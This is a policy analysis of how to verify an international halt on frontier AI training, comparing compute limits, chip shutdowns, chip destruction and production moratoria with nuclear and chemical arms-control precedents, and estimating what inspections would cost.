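A complete shutdown removes or greatly reduces most of the threshold regime's problems, while the floor removes none of them. But hidden chips are at least as hard to find under a complete shutdown as under a near-total halt.

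There could be enough hidden chips to threaten all three regimes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, though not always to a building. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A cluster of a million chips that performed like H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^26 in 28 hours. A secret cluster of that size is unlikely, but a small fraction of those chips would be enough to break MIRI's limit.

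### A wide margin and a low limit

The buffer in MIRI's limit makes small counting errors less important. Suppose a company reports a run of 10^24 FLOP but actually used twice as much. The run would break the rule but still be only 1/250 the size of the largest runs of 2025. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a twofold error could decide whether a company has to publish a safety plan, so companies with runs near the line would have a reason to dispute the count.

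The buffer also gives inspectors some time after a violation begins. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, but would need about 19 months to match the largest runs of 2025. Inspectors would therefore need to account for 99.97 percent of a data centre's chip time to catch every breach of the limit, but could catch a run on the scale of 2025's largest with far less precision.

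Negotiators could use this difference by keeping the legal limit at 10^24 FLOP and designing the monitoring to detect larger runs with near certainty and smaller ones with reasonable probability. Better training methods would shrink the buffer, so this approach would be safe only while the research ban worked. It also wouldn't stop the operators of a site that inspectors never found from training until they had used up the whole buffer.

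### Switching chips off

MIRI's agreement already provides for a shutdown site by site, because it requires operators to power off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could exploit security flaws in current technology to get around remote monitoring, so they expect that, at first, either inspectors will have to stay on site or the chips will have to stay off.

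Cutting the power is easy to verify from outside. Scher and Thiergart describe disconnecting a data centre from both its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors could then check its power draw, find out what generators it has, and perhaps use thermal imaging. This would intrude less on a military site than any method of checking inference, since foreign inspectors might not need to enter the server rooms or learn what the computers were for.

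The check is less precise if the building still needs electricity for other things. A site with 100,000 H100s normally draws about 120 megawatts. If lighting, security systems and ordinary servers account for 1 percent of that, an operator who diverted that much power could run 1,000 H100s and complete a banned run in 12 days. Unplugging a whole building would also stop any important work that its other computers do. Both problems are reasons to house AI chips separately. Otherwise operators would have to unplug individual servers, and inspectors would need cameras or visits to confirm it.

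Inspectors must also make sure that the unplugged chips are all the chips on the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says an operator could hide unreported chips by leaving them among the reported ones, keeping them in a secret room, or moving them during an inspection to an area that the inspectors will not visit again. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can compare with the declared inventory. Identifiers expose an extra chip only if inspectors see it, so they would still have to search the building.

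A shutdown would also make the research ban somewhat easier to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists the computing that experiments require as one of the factors that determine whether states can verify such a ban. With no lawful AI clusters, researchers could not test a new training method without revealing a violation. They could still develop theory and collect data on ordinary computers, and their results would be ready to use whenever the chips were switched back on.

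The Executive Council's veto weakens the power-off rule because, read literally, it would let the United States or China block an order to power off its own data centre. The agreement also mentions devices that would let the council disable chips remotely, an option missing from the earlier draft on the website for If Anyone Builds It. But the council acts only by consensus, so it could not disable a member's chips without that member's consent. Using the veto would at least warn the other country. To make the rule binding, a final treaty would have to deny a country a vote on its own sites.

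Even a perfectly verified shutdown is easy to reverse. The chips work again once the power is back on, and copies of the existing models will probably still be available. A government that expelled its inspectors could run those models again almost immediately, and a site with 100,000 H100s could match the compute of the largest 2025 training runs in about two months. MIRI's agreement requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and the coalition may use that time to make sure the state does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a state that restarts its chips without notice would bypass this procedure.

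### Destroying chips

Destroying chips would be much harder to reverse and would therefore give other states more warning. When owners want to scrap chips, MIRI's agreement requires officials to supervise the destruction, use approved methods and record the destruction in a certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. Without such rules, an owner could report a chip as scrapped and keep using it.

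The same procedure could work for the world's whole stock of chips. At one chip a minute, one inspector would need about 170 working years to certify all 20.2 million, and 1,000 inspectors would need about two months. Arms control offers an encouraging precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

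Money is a larger obstacle than labour. Replacing 20.2 million chips would cost roughly $630 billion at MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. Owners could claim less for older or weaker chips, but the total would still be very large. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use.

Destroying the chips would also increase the advantage of anyone who cheated. If every declared chip were gone, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s might have the only working AI cluster in the world. If the chips had only been switched off, other governments could restart theirs to study the threat or defend their networks. So although destruction would slow an open breach, it would be safest only once governments were confident that they had found nearly all the chips.

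### Stopping the production of new chips

Governments could also leave existing chips alone and halt production of new ones. Barnett and colleagues proposed this moratorium in 2025, reasoning that the hardware for dangerous AI might not exist yet. They cited forecasts that AI computing would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The chips come from only dozens of highly advanced factories, which are large, expensive and fragile.

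Rival states could check that a factory is closed with satellite images and electricity readings. Barnett and colleagues give verifiable factory shutdowns their highest grade for technical readiness, but grade inspections of working factories "medium". They think a state could impose the moratorium unilaterally as a last resort, and that this possibility might encourage rivals to coordinate.

A factory that also makes phone chips is a harder case, because closing it would cut off supply to phone makers, while keeping it open would require inspectors to confirm that it makes no AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect this check to be manageable because today's AI chips have unusually large memory and specialised circuits. But they point out that a production ban would still need some monitoring, so it would not eliminate factory inspections.

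The main weakness of the moratorium is the existing stock of chips. A company with a million H100-equivalent chips could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, about 60 times as much as one of the largest training runs of 2025. The hope that the necessary hardware does not exist has become less plausible with each year of chip production since 2025. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon it starts.

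Better methods could also outpace the loss of old chips. Suppose a fifth of the stock failed each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold. The effective computing power of the remaining chips would still grow 2.4-fold each year. Barnett and colleagues think that restricting research and controlling existing chips would help, but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. At these rates, a delay that long would be possible only if research slowed considerably or dangerous AI needed far more computing than the world now has.

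MIRI's agreement applies the same idea more narrowly. A factory must halt production of AI chips if inspectors cannot track its output, and may resume once they can. The Executive Council can also limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. This would prevent states from stockpiling chips while keeping existing services supplied.

A production halt is most useful when combined with a search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can escape control, governments only have to find the ones that were missing when the agreement began. The number of missing chips would then fall as they wore out. But a secret project could store some of its chips and use them later, so the problem might last longer than a few years.

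### Why MIRI rejects a general shutdown

Scher and colleagues rejected both a general power-off and the destruction of existing chips because they think governments can track chips and verify their use. Barnett likewise treats powering off as a last resort, for when states no longer trust less costly monitoring.

The strength of this argument depends on how well the verification methods work. If inspectors could not rule out secret training at most large sites, MIRI's own power-off rule would produce something close to a general shutdown. The main practical difference between the two kinds of agreement is therefore that a near-total halt lets chips run unless verification fails, while a complete shutdown keeps them off even if verification works well.

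Owners' incentives are a stronger reason to permit inference. MIRI's agreement lets an owner who declares a cluster keep earning money from it, whereas under a complete shutdown owners could use their hardware only by hiding it. More owners would therefore try to hide chips under a shutdown, and technicians who had lost their jobs might be willing to help them.

Under a shutdown, any running AI cluster would be proof of a violation, but inspectors would still have to find it. Its operators could not hide it among lawful AI data centres, since there would be none, but they could still pass it off as one of the many data centres that do other work.

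A temporary shutdown might combine some advantages of both approaches. Negotiators could require the largest sites to stay off while inspectors counted their chips and limited their network links. Each site could restart once it passed inspection. Owners would have a reason to cooperate quickly, and nobody could use the first weeks for a last training run at a declared site. Customers would lose some services during the shutdown, so hospitals and other essential users would need access to sites that restarted early.

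### Two limits on nuclear tests

Arms control negotiators have faced the choice between a small allowance and a total ban before. The United States and the Soviet Union chose an allowance in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Article I banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976, and left smaller ones lawful. The numerical limit avoided disputes over wording, which is the benefit Scher and colleagues see in such limits, but the two countries spent years disagreeing about how to measure the size of the explosions.

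Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant earthquake sensors. The uncertainty was about a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could look like one of 75 or 300. Rock under the main Soviet test site also carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger to American analysts who relied on Nevada data. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

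The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1984 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Four years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found the Soviet record consistent with the limit. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after a new protocol let each country take measurements at the other's test site when a planned explosion exceeded 50 kilotons.

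Inspectors of a declared training run would have much better evidence than the seismologists had. They would know the code, the number of chips and the running time, and MIRI's wide buffer would make a twofold error tolerable. The comparison fails for undeclared training, because foreign sensors can detect a large nuclear explosion from across the world but could not reliably detect a hidden training run. The agreement on slight breaches is still worth copying, because it would keep a small counting error from becoming a crisis.

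Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, decided against allowing tests below a set yield. American officials had considered permitting yields of up to about two kilograms of TNT, and other nuclear powers wanted larger exceptions. The final text bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". That ended the bargaining over yield limits, but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States still conducts plutonium experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and it considers them lawful.

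The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. In many places the network can detect much smaller explosions, but not those with yields close to zero. The US State Department has accused Russia of tests that produced a small nuclear yield and has raised concerns about China. Both governments deny wrongdoing. On-site inspections might help settle such disputes, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by several more countries, including the United States and China.

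A complete shutdown of AI chips would have the same gap between what it bans and what inspectors can detect. It would also need to define an AI chip, since a ban on every chip capable of AI work would include those in gaming computers. The gap may matter more for computing than for nuclear tests. A very small nuclear test has limited use for a weapons programme and ends in an instant, whereas a small hidden cluster can add to the same training run for years.

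### Small allowances for chemicals and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to MIRI's system of limits. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin. The convention's Verification Annex lets each country hold up to one tonne of these chemicals in total for research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Each country may make them at one declared small-scale facility, and certain other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it and receives no routine inspections.

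The annex limits production capacity as well as quantity. At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. MIRI's limit on chip holdings has a similar purpose. Inspectors visit the declared facilities and compare the facilities' records with what they find.

Countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad, which soon delayed shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts to test seafood. In 1999 the members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams. MIRI's notice rule for chip transfers, which also has no minimum amount, could cause similar delays.

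Lawful small-scale work can also help an accused state deny responsibility. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Russia denied involvement and named several European countries as possible sources. The Czech president then said that a military institute in his country had made a small quantity of a related agent for tests and destroyed it. Novichok agents were not yet on Schedule 1, but the case shows how permitted defensive research can complicate an accusation. A state caught with several small chip clusters could likewise point to permitted small-scale computing in its defence.

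The Chemical Weapons Convention's allowances have needed little adjustment since it entered into force in 1997, partly because 100 grams of sarin is no more dangerous now than it was then. A halt's allowances could not be assumed to be as stable, because sixteen chips become more useful whenever training methods improve. Chips in different places can also be combined over the internet, unlike chemicals in separate laboratories.

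The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made a more serious mistake with its small quantities protocol, which from the 1970s suspended most routine safeguards in countries with very little nuclear material. A country could qualify with up to one kilogram of plutonium or an equivalent amount of enriched uranium, and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, as long as none of it was in a nuclear facility. Under the original version, the country did not have to give the agency an initial report of its material, and the agency had no right to routine inspections, so it had little means of checking whether the country still qualified.

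The agency's board revised the protocol in September 2005. The revision barred countries with an existing or planned nuclear facility from using the protocol, and required the others to report their material, tell the agency early about any plans for a facility, and accept inspections. But it applied only to countries that agreed to it, and some still had the original version almost two decades later. Saudi Arabia, for example, kept the old protocol while it built its first research reactor, and didn't announce until 2023 that it would give the protocol up.

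The IAEA's experience supports keeping a register of small chip holdings, which MIRI decided against. The revised protocol is also a reason to give inspectors a right to visit, even if they would rarely use it. It would make most sense to include such rules from the start, since a country that already benefits from looser rules has little reason to accept stricter ones.

The comparison has limits here too. A country with ten tonnes of natural uranium still needs large facilities to turn it into a bomb, but the owner of 16 H100s can start training immediately. The protocol also covers around a hundred governments, while small chip clusters may belong to thousands of universities and firms.

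### What inspections would cost

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the limit falls, because more people could then break it, but they give no figures. MIRI's agreement lets the Executive Council set the budget, which its members would fund. No full cost estimate for an AI halt is available, so the budgets of existing inspection bodies are the best guide.

In recent years, the IAEA has spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with about 500 staff, has had an annual budget of around €80 million. The body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has had about $130 million a year, much of it for its monitoring network.

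Keeping four inspectors around the clock at each of 500 data centres would take 8,500 staff and cost roughly €1.4 billion a year, assuming the same cost per employee as at the chemical weapons body, about €160,000. A shutdown would be far cheaper to supervise. If four inspectors spent two days a month at each site and relied on seals and cameras the rest of the time, about 220 staff could do the work for €35 million a year.

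The IAEA's spending suggests a higher cost for verifying a shutdown. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under the agency's supervision, so it spends an average of a little over €200,000 a year on each. At that rate, monitoring 500 data centres would cost about €107 million a year. The agency's methods suit powered-off chips, since it already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to supplement its visits.

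Inspecting known sites would thus cost perhaps 13 to 40 times as much under a near-total halt as under a complete shutdown. But the extra cost, well over €1 billion a year, is small compared with the value of the services that a shutdown would end, so saving money on inspections is a poor reason to switch everything off. These estimates exclude the cost of developing new monitoring devices, compensating owners and searching for hidden chips. Intelligence agencies would do much of that searching, and they do not usually publish what it costs.
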